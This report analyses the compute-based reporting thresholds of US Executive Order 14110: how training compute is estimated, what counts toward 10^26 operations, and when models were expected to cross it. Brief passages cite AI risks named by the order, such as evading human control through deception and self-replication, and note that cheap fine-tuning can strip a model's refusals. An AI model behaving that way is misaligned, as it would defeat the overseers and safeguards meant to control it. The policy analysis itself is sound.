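# The reporting thresholds of US Executive Order 14110 and when AI models crossed them

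## The 2023 order, its reporting duty and how training compute is measured

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Its 36 pages covered consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 required private companies to tell the federal government about the largest AI models they were training and the largest computing clusters they held. The order set numerical thresholds for both. For most models, the threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training.

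That quantity is called training compute, and no one can determine it by inspecting a finished model. The developer knows it or can calculate it from its own records. Everyone else has to estimate it, and the estimates range from nearly exact to little better than a guess at the order of magnitude.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose a reporting duty on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The duty also covered any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster".

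The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of its data without human labels). The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from reaching these abilities.

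Developers of such models owed the government, on an ongoing basis, information about:

- any current or planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity protection of the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and the steps the company had taken to meet safety objectives.

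The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Cluster owners had to disclose only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Section 4.2(a) required disclosure but did not allow the government to approve, delay or forbid a training run.

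The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President steer industry toward national defense needs. Under the U.S. Code, the President may obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act. This power had already been delegated to the Commerce Department and, within it, to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which surveyed companies in January 2024.

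BIS explained its reasoning in a proposed rule published on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software would come to depend on dual-use models, so the government needed to know who was building the models and whether they were reliable and secure. This argument about industrial supply fits a little awkwardly with the demand for red-team results on biological weapons. To justify collecting those results, BIS argued that the defense industry also had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models, and that officials could not judge which countermeasures to fund without knowing what the models could do. The agency also promised to keep submissions confidential, so the public has to use other sources to find out when a model passed a threshold.

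### The three thresholds

Section 4.2(b) supplied the numbers.

| Threshold | What it covered | Trigger | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used in training | Total work done |
| Biological | Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations used in training | Total work done |
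| Cluster | Machines in a single datacenter, networked at over 100 Gbit/s | Theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI | Speed of the hardware |

The figures in the table applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting. The order told the Secretary to do this in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then to update the conditions "as needed on a regular basis". In its 2024 proposal, BIS still described updating the conditions as future work, to be done as the technology advanced.

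The stopgap also used a different kind of test from the definition. The definition depends on what a model can do, and a company can hardly know before training whether its model will help a novice make a weapon. It does know roughly how many operations the training will take, so the interim clause counted those instead.

Section 4.2(c) required the Secretary to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models with a potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for these models reused two of the figures. A model had to both need more than 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster of the size in the table.

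### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores with a fractional part. The order defined the term slightly more broadly, as any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. It also counted operations on whole numbers, called integer operations, in the same way.

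Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The common spellings "FLOPs" (a plural) and "FLOPS" (a speed) make the two easy to confuse. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s would perform 10^26 FLOP in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster a hundred times slower would take a little over three years.

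Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is debatable which operations to count, especially those after the main training stage. Counting the main stage is enough for the arithmetic below.

### Counting operations from parameters and data

The most direct estimate of a language model's training compute uses only its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) its developer trained it on.

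Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. A backward pass then works out how to correct the parameters. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass computes two sets of corrections for each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs, and each set takes about as many operations as the forward pass. That adds four operations, for a total of six. If the developer runs the same data through the model twice, the tokens count twice.

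Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good model for practising the training compute calculation because Meta disclosed nearly everything about it. Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is a little over a third of the general threshold of 10^26 operations. The model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. A corpus of that size is plausible. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series with 36 trillion tokens each. But a developer with enough compute for 10^26 operations would more likely have enlarged the model as well. Meta fitted a rule for the best split between model size and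 data, and extrapolating it to 10^26 gives roughly 600 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens.

NVIDIA, which makes the chips, publishes a fuller count for the same model that is 9% higher than the rule of six gives. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations, and the rule gives 1.99 × 10^16. Most of the gap comes from attention, the step that relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so a formula based on parameters alone misses part of it. Using NVIDIA's count raises Llama's total to about 4.1 × 10^25 operations, which leaves it on the same side of the reporting threshold.

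Larger errors come from putting the wrong number into the formula. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. *ÜberWeb*'s table includes one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Its training on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times too high. Some authors also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation instead of the usual two, which halves the result.

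### Estimating from chips and time

If a developer keeps the size of the model or its data secret, the hardware offers another way in.

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × training time

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum for a chip. Utilization is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, and it always falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's guide to its widely used database of AI models, says utilization is usually 30 to 50% for large runs.

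Llama 3.1 405B allows a check on this method too. Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's figures for the model family, lists 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 for the 405B model. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format Meta used, so those hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. Meta reports utilization of 38 to 43%, which lowers the estimate to between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

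That is 10 to 25% above the count from parameters and tokens. Lost time probably explains much of the difference, since a cluster of 16,000 chips breaks down often. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone in the period it recorded. If the chip-hours include this lost time, average utilization over the whole run was closer to 35%.

Outsiders rarely have such good inputs. Precision, the number format in which the chips calculate, matters most because an H100's peak speed doubles in an 8-bit format, to 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. If an analyst knew Llama's chip-hours but wrongly assumed 8-bit training and 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations. That would put the model over the threshold, when it actually used only about a third of that amount. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can because hardware estimates usually need an assumption about utilization.

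### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Some developers disclose neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it. Analysts can still estimate the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI did this while compiling a list of models above 10^25 FLOP. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute was known. It then used each curve to estimate the compute that matched an undisclosed model's score, and took the median across all the benchmarks available.

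This method can overestimate the training compute of newer models, because developers keep learning to get better performance from the same compute. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the others and whose compute would have been overestimated. It also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra compute while answering and their scores may therefore relate differently to the compute used in training.

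Epoch AI also tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, withholding each in turn and estimating its compute from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Alibaba's Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10^24 and the true figure was 3.0 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 when Epoch AI withheld only that model and 4.6 × 10^25 when it withheld the whole Llama 3 family. The true figure was 3.8 × 10^25.

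An error of a factor of five can leave it unclear whether a model crossed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's benchmark estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and an error of that size would put the true figure anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^26. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes the top of that range less likely. None of the test models that Epoch AI lists used more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the test gives no direct evidence of how accurate the method is near or above 10^26.

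Epoch AI grades the training compute estimates in its database by how far off they might be, whichever method produced them. "Confident" means a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Taken at face value, these grades mean that a "Confident" estimate must exceed 3 × 10^26 before its whole interval is above the general threshold. A "Likely" estimate must exceed 10^27, and a "Speculative" one about 3 × 10^27.

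## What counted toward the general threshold of 10^26 operations

Executive Order 14110 defined a model and an operation but not training, and it gave no method for counting operations. Two people with the same complete training records could therefore disagree about whether a model had passed 10^26 operations.

### The wording of the threshold

The general threshold applied to "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The order's text in the Federal Register defines an AI model as a component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. A commercial chatbot usually contains several such components. If its developer trains a chat model and a separate safety filter, they appear to be two models under this definition, each with its own count of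 operations. The order has no rule for when a new version of a model counts as a new one.

The words "was trained" describe completed training, but the clause is meant to enforce a duty to report "ongoing or planned" training. On a strict reading, a company halfway through a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations had not yet trained a model that met the threshold. The clause on foreign cloud customers avoids this problem because it covers a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, which a company can work out in advance. Using the planned total in both places makes the most sense, though the text is unclear on this point.

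The meaning of "trained" is less clear. The closest clue is the order's definition of machine learning, as techniques for training algorithms "to improve performance at a task based on data". Fine-tuning fits that description, and so does reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good outputs. Running a second model to write the training data fits it poorly. But "using" is a loose word, and a developer who runs 10^25 operations to generate practice problems for a model has, in an everyday sense, used those operations to train it.

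"Computing power" here must mean a total, because the unit is operations, not operations per second. The order sets no period for counting them, so operations from an earlier year count as much as recent ones.

The order counted any "assignment", the storing of a value, as an operation, which could also change the total. Training consists mostly of multiply-accumulate steps, D = A × B + C, which engineers conventionally count as two operations. Counting the storage of D as a third would raise a model's total from 7 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. A note in the proposed rule that BIS published in 2024 sets the number at two. This also rules out counting the whole step as one operation, which would have cut a model's total from 1.8 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25.

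### The number and the dual-use definition

A model could easily meet the dual-use definition but not the threshold, or the reverse, because the definition depends on capability, data and size, while the threshold depends only on the number of operations.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so its developer would have had nothing to report under the general threshold. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would still meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, even if it refused such requests. Paul Scharre explained in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of annotations from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that further training costing a few hundred dollars can often remove a model's refusals.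 The definition therefore includes models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks.

Conversely, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations only on video of roads would exceed the threshold but not meet the definition, because it would not have learned from broad data or work across a wide range of contexts. A language model above the threshold would be very unlikely to fall outside the definition only because it had too few parameters. With 8 billion parameters, it would need about 2,100 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, nearly sixty times as many as Alibaba used for its small Qwen3 models.

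Until the Secretary of Commerce wrote permanent conditions, the order directed the Secretary to require compliance for "any model" above the threshold. The company with the road-video model could have objected that the reporting duty fell on developers of "potential dual-use foundation models", and that everything they had to disclose concerned such models. But this objection is hard to sustain because the order set a separate threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, nearly all of which would fail the definition's requirement of broad data. If models also had to meet the definition, that threshold would have applied to almost nothing.

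The threshold worked as a first filter. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute this way, to identify models for notification and closer study, and then using evaluations to help decide what safeguards those models need. The order had no other way to cover a dangerous model below the threshold unless the Secretary changed the conditions. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the act's compute threshold, as Erben, Negele and colleagues note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

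BIS's proposed rule was unclear about whether a model above the threshold also had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The preamble states that the reporting requirements "are intended to apply to dual-use foundation models that meet technical conditions", which implies that it did. The regulation's text covers "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations and does not mention the definition at that point. The road-video company would therefore have had to notify BIS under the text but not under the preamble. Courts and agencies ordinarily follow a regulation's text over its preamble, so the threshold alone would probably have determined whether the company had to report here too. The definition would have mattered at the next step, when BIS sent the company questions, most of them about dual-use foundation models.

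### What the proposed rule added

BIS defined training, or a training run, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". The definition expressly includes techniques used in pretraining and fine-tuning, so both counted under this rule. Its example of a fine-tuning technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer.

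The order's threshold was worded for models that had already been trained, but the proposal would have required a company to notify BIS if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or planned to conduct one within six months. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October.

BIS's fix created another problem because its proposed threshold applies to a training run, not to a model as the order's does. Under the order, it is natural to count all the operations used to train a model. BIS used "training" and "training run" as a single term for any learning process, without explaining where one process ends and the next begins. A developer that trains a model in several stages could therefore count them as one run or several, which could determine whether it had to report.

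### Published conventions for counting

The order came with no official manual for counting operations. The only detailed guidance discussed here from the period when the order was in force is the 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies. The brief is a set of recommendations from the companies that would have had to report. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much stricter approach, designed to stop developers from gaming the count. It would include everything a developer puts into producing the finished system, except free, openly available resources and work done purely to reduce risks to society.

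The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, six months after the order was rescinded, explain how to count toward the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The Act is more specific than the order was about what counts. It refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training and names pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as parts of it. The guidelines generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions.

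| Item | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
| Training a "teacher" model | Not addressed | Count | Leave out |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Count | Count unless the data are public |
| Discarded versions or failed experiments | Leave out | Count | Leave out |
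| Training behind another developer's open model | Not addressed | Leave out | Count if the new model uses its weights |
| Permitted error | 5% from approximations | Reasonable estimates | 30% |

The Forum and the Commission agree that precision should not affect the count. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although it takes the chip less work. The order's wording leads to the same result because it does not weight operations by precision.

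They also agree on leaving out repeated calculations, although a literal reading of the order includes them because the chips perform them to train the model. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations to the usual six per parameter and token, which would raise a model's total from 8 × 10^25 operations to about 1.07 × 10^26. The Forum argues that repeated calculations should be excluded because they replace stored information and don't make the model more capable.

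Neither the order nor the proposed rule specified a margin of error. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer could report 8 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^26. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. They consider errors of this size tolerable because compute thresholds work in factors of ten. That is a fair defence for most models, but it does not help a developer whose model is close to the threshold.

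### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

If a developer pretrains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. That passes the order's threshold if reinforcement learning counts as training, as it does in the ordinary sense of the word. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, also interprets the order as requiring the sum of pretraining and post-training.

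The rule BIS proposed counts reinforcement learning as training but does not specify whether to add up the operations from different stages. If the two stages form one process, the developer has a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations to report, but if they are separate processes, both runs are below the threshold and it has nothing to report. Adding the stages fits the rule's purpose better, since otherwise a developer could avoid notification by splitting up its training.

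The figure of 3 × 10^25 depends on whether producing answers counts as training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and then learns from them, and producing them can take most of the computation. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it about 10^11, over 500 times fewer. If the developer in this example used 2.5 × 10^25 operations to produce answers and counted only the remaining 5 × 10^24, its total would drop to 9.5 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count the operations used to produce answers, because the answers depend on the current state of the model and are of little use for training a different one. The proposed definition, "any process by which" a model learns, is broad enough to cover both steps, though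 BIS did not say so explicitly.

Reinforcement learning often needs a separate reward model to score the answers. The European Commission does not count the operations used to train the reward model, but Casper and colleagues would. Casper and colleagues would also let a developer exclude training that only reduced risk, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. The order contains no such exemption.

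These distinctions mattered less when officials wrote the order. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act, and that post-training for reasoning later grew much faster.

### Distilled models and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". If the teacher was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and the student with 2 × 10^25, the order is most naturally read as treating them as two models, of which only the teacher passes the threshold. Under the proposed rule, a US company would likewise have had to notify BIS of the teacher's training run, even if it never released the teacher, but not of the student's.

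Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. They would add the teacher's training to the student's total, bringing it to 2.2 × 10^26 operations. They worry that the student inherits ability that its own count does not reflect. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The European Commission's draft guidelines also counted the training of teacher models, according to Casper and colleagues, but the final version leaves it out. Under the order, the loophole would have been widest when the teacher came from a foreign company with no duty to report to the US government.

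Synthetic data raises a similar problem, except that the other model supplies finished text for the developer to train on. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as the model's pretraining. At that ratio, generating the data for a model trained with 8.5 × 10^25 operations would take another 2.1 × 10^25, for a total of 1.06 × 10^26.

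The order does not mention these operations, and Epoch AI interprets it as leaving them out. The proposed rule supports that interpretation, since generating data is a different process from learning from them and has to happen first. Leaving the operations out keeps the model under 10^26, but the European Commission's method would put it over if the data were private. The Commission would also count the operations used to generate text that the developer threw away, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues would leave the operations out if other developers could reuse the data to train other models.

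### Discarded runs

Suppose a developer tries ten designs at 2 × 10^25 operations each, abandons nine and releases the tenth. The project has used 2 × 10^26 operations, but the order's threshold applies to each model separately, and none reached it. The proposed rule applies the threshold to each run, with the same result. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the nine abandoned versions because the final model contains no information from them. Casper and colleagues would include them, which would put the project over the threshold.

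Abandoning a model did not exempt it, however. A single failed run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would have met both the order's test and the proposed one, since both applied to any model a company trained, released or not. A branch also no longer counts as discarded if the developer later merges it into the final model. The Forum recommends adding up the computation when developers combine separately trained models and train the result further. The European Commission includes the training behind any weights that go into a merger.

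### Fine-tuning another company's model

The general threshold covered a model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, without specifying who did the training. Taken literally, the order could have required reports from every company that made a small adjustment to a large open model. For example, a company that downloaded a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with another 10^23 would have had a model above the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum proposed that a developer with several variants of its own foundation model report only the best one in a six-month period. That would not have helped an outside company with a single variant.

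The proposed rule solves this by assigning each run to whoever conducted it. The second company's run used only 10^23 operations, so the company would have had nothing to report. The original developer would have had to report its own run if it was a covered US person.

But the solution fails when the total passes the threshold only after the model changes hands. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the final model has used 1.1 × 10^26. The European Commission would count the base model's operations toward the total. Casper and colleagues would exempt them if the base model was already openly available, but they suggest not exempting them if the same developer released it within the previous six months. This would prevent a developer from publishing a half-finished model to reset its own count. Under the order's wording, the second company's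 model would be reportable. Under the proposed rule, neither company would have had to report the model to BIS, because neither conducted a run above 10^26.

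## What officials expected the thresholds to cover

When Biden signed the order in October 2023, officials believed that every AI model on the market was below the general threshold of 10^26 operations. They expected the next generation of models to exceed it, and the order directed the Commerce Department to keep the figure up to date. Any one of these expectations could fail without the others failing. For example, if Commerce had raised the figure before any model reached it, the order could have failed to cover the generation of models it was written for.

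### What officials told reporters

CIO Dive, a news site for corporate technology managers, quoted a senior administration official as saying that, in the official's understanding, the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market". The official called the measure "a primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models" and said the White House had not considered restrictions on systems that were already public, such as removing them from the market.

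The phrase "my understanding" suggests the official was passing on someone else's estimate. The article also gave the threshold in the wrong unit, operations per second. A machine that fast could have trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in about a fifth of a second.

Paul Scharre of CNAS heard much the same from an official at a White House briefing. He recalled the official explaining that the administration had set the threshold to leave out current models but probably include the next state-of-the-art generation (Henshall, 2023, *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, TIME). Neither article names its official, and the two officials may be the same person, so the articles only weakly confirm each other.

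A White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would "apply to all future commercial AI models in the US", according to *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster. That was wrong about the reporting thresholds, which excluded smaller commercial models. The firm called it an "unanswered question" whether the order covered any model whose details were public.

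### The missing explanation for the figures

Neither the order nor the rule BIS proposed in 2024 gives a reason for choosing 10^26. The aim officials described rules out some thresholds but fits more than one. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would also have excluded it, and one of 2 × 10^26 could still have included its successors. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, called the number arbitrary.

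Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told CNBC the day after the order was signed that companies would have to disclose their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", as Henshall reports. In June 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described the reporting requirement on a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024) as a way to make sure that companies ran safety tests. He did not mention the 10^26 threshold.

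Buchanan came closer to the subject that December at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the event's transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he describes the administration's approach to AI as a "light touch" and says he was convinced of the importance of computing power before he joined the government. Those views might well lead someone to favor a high compute threshold, but they don't explain why it should be 10^26 rather than, say, a third of that or three times as much.

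The order and the proposed rule give no reasons for the biological and cluster thresholds either. Tim Fist, another contributor to the CNAS annotations on the order, offered an interpretation of both. He thought the biological threshold was meant to cover narrow models built for biology, which the general threshold would miss. He thought these models could be dangerous because someone could reverse a system trained to find therapeutic drugs and use it to find harmful substances.

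Fist linked the cluster threshold to the general one by calculating that a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second, running at 30% utilization, would take about 40 days to perform 10^26 operations. He estimated that this was around three times the computing capacity OpenAI had probably used to train GPT-4. On that estimate, the cluster threshold was also aimed at the next generation of models, though he pointed out that a developer could train an equally large model on a smaller cluster by taking longer. This was a think-tank analyst's interpretation, which the government did not adopt in the order or the proposed rule.

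### What outsiders forecast

Most outside commentators agreed that no existing model exceeded the general threshold. Henshall stated this as fact, citing Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 had used about a fifth of the threshold amount. But OpenAI had not published a figure, and Scharre's estimate of 2 × 10^25 came from leaked information. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Executive Order*, thought that probably no existing model qualified, but he saw "some chance" that GPT-4 did. That would require the leaked figure to be too low by a factor of five.

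Scientific American expected the rule to apply to the next version of OpenAI's GPT. This was reasonable, because OpenAI had increased training compute about 64-fold between GPT-3, for which Morrison Foerster gives 3.14 × 10^23 operations, and GPT-4. A fivefold increase over GPT-4 would have been enough to reach the threshold, and another 64-fold increase would have produced a model of 1.3 × 10^27 operations, thirteen times the threshold.

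The commentators did not say when "the next generation" would arrive, but readers could have estimated a date from the growth rates published at the time. Fivefold growth takes about 2.3 doublings, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Henshall cited Epoch AI's finding that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. In the CNAS annotations, Scharre put the doubling time for large models at roughly ten months and concluded that a model "could" meet the threshold soon.

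The table starts from 2 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to reach 10^26 | Forecast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's rate, cited by Henshall | 6 months | 4 times | 14 months | May 2024 |
| The step from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 | About 5.6 months | About 4.5 times | 13 months | April 2024 |
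| Scharre's rate for large models | 10 months | 2.3 times | 23 months | February 2025 |

Starting from 2.1 × 10^25, Epoch AI's more exact estimate for GPT-4, brings the May date forward by about two weeks.

Analysts now often describe frontier training compute as growing by a factor of four to five a year. Epoch AI published that range in 2024, after the order was signed, but the lower figure was already available in October 2023 as a doubling every six months. A forecast that the threshold would be crossed in spring 2024 was therefore reasonable at the signing, and OpenAI's own history supported it. A forecast of early 2025 was also reasonable. It used a slower growth rate for large models, the kind the threshold was meant to include, and put the crossing a few weeks after the order ended.

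These forecasts use release dates, but companies also had to report planned and ongoing training. If the faster trend held, a developer with a model due out in May 2024 would probably have been training it, or at least planning to, by late January, the deadline for Commerce to require these reports.

Some people expected companies to try to stay under the thresholds. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that the threshold could encourage developers to get similar performance from less compute, especially if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. Morrison Foerster predicted the same for both models and clusters. The firm compared this to the US limits on chip exports, after which Nvidia designed a line of chips that fell just under the limit. If developers had done this, the next generation of models could have had the abilities that worried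 officials while staying below 10^26 operations.

People also disagreed about whether the government should have waited for the next generation of models. One reader of Mowshowitz's post called the threshold "unreasonably high". The reader argued that reporting was a small burden for a company, while many people thought a model trained with 10^26 operations had a real chance of being catastrophically dangerous within three to five years. Mowshowitz replied that a much lower threshold would have immediately affected companies other than the major AI developers, caused a backlash, and been very hard to get the administration to accept. He thought 10^26 was about right for a requirement that only made companies report.

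The reader has the stronger argument about cost, at least for companies that keep good records. Mowshowitz's reply concerns what was politically possible, and the officials' remarks fit it, since they presented the exclusion of current models as a feature of the policy. Their decision also matched the view that future models would pose the worst dangers. CNAS's annotators described the security risks named in the order as somewhat speculative, with early signs in existing models that future ones might have the relevant abilities.

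### The estimate of zero to 15 companies

BIS gave the clearest official account almost a year later, in its proposed rule of September 2024. It assessed that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters at the time of publication, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies.

The range is wide, given that BIS had sent a mandatory survey to likely developers more than seven months before. BIS did not explain how it arrived at either end. It also gave a single range for models and clusters together, so a company could have been among the 15 because it owned a large cluster, without having trained a model above 10^26. The estimate therefore implies only that at most 15 companies had such models, and possibly none did.

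BIS's estimate of zero to 15 companies was part of its certification that the proposed rule would not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses. Without that certification, a federal agency must analyze how a proposed rule would affect small businesses. BIS only had to show that no small business was likely to have the computing power to reach the thresholds. It did not need a narrower estimate for that purpose, which helps explain the wide range.

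BIS appears to have expected some reports, because its proposal also estimated that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were fifteen companies. This is compatible with no company exceeding the thresholds, because a company with nothing above them could still have had plans to report.

BIS also wrote that the order's minimum computational threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", citing a survey of large AI models that Epoch AI had published in April 2024. By September the survey was five months old. If compute was still doubling every six months, the amount used to train the largest models would have grown by about 80% in that time.

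The claim is hard to reconcile with the faster forecast from 2023. At that rate, compute would have doubled three times in the eighteen months after GPT-4, taking the largest models to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, above the threshold. With a doubling time of ten months, they would have been at about 7 × 10^25, still below it. BIS's account fits the slower rate better, although "virtually all" allowed for an exception or two. The agency also referred only to models in use, and a developer might have had a larger one in training.

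### The lower figure for biological models

BIS's sentence about the minimum threshold is false if taken literally. The order's lowest threshold for models was the biological one, 10^23 operations, and many models in use had exceeded that amount. GPT-3 was trained with three times as much in 2020, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had used 380 times as much by July 2024. Neither was trained mainly on biological data, but they show how common it had become to train models with at least 10^23 operations.

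BIS must have meant the general threshold. Its proposed rule contained no other threshold for models, because BIS had decided to cover biological models in a separate survey. On that reading the sentence is at least plausible, but it isn't evidence about biological models, some of which had already passed 10^23 operations.

The same caution applies to the remark that the order would not catch any system on the market. Both press accounts of the briefing remarks concern the 10^26 threshold, so they are not evidence that officials also expected no models above the biological threshold. The estimate of zero to 15 companies is not evidence of this either, because BIS made it for a rule that excluded biological models.

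### The expectation that the figures would change

Scharre thought the Secretary of Commerce's duty to update the thresholds answered a common criticism, that the field moves too fast for any fixed amount of compute to stay useful. Morrison Foerster suggested that the question of which existing models were covered would probably be moot once the Secretary acted.

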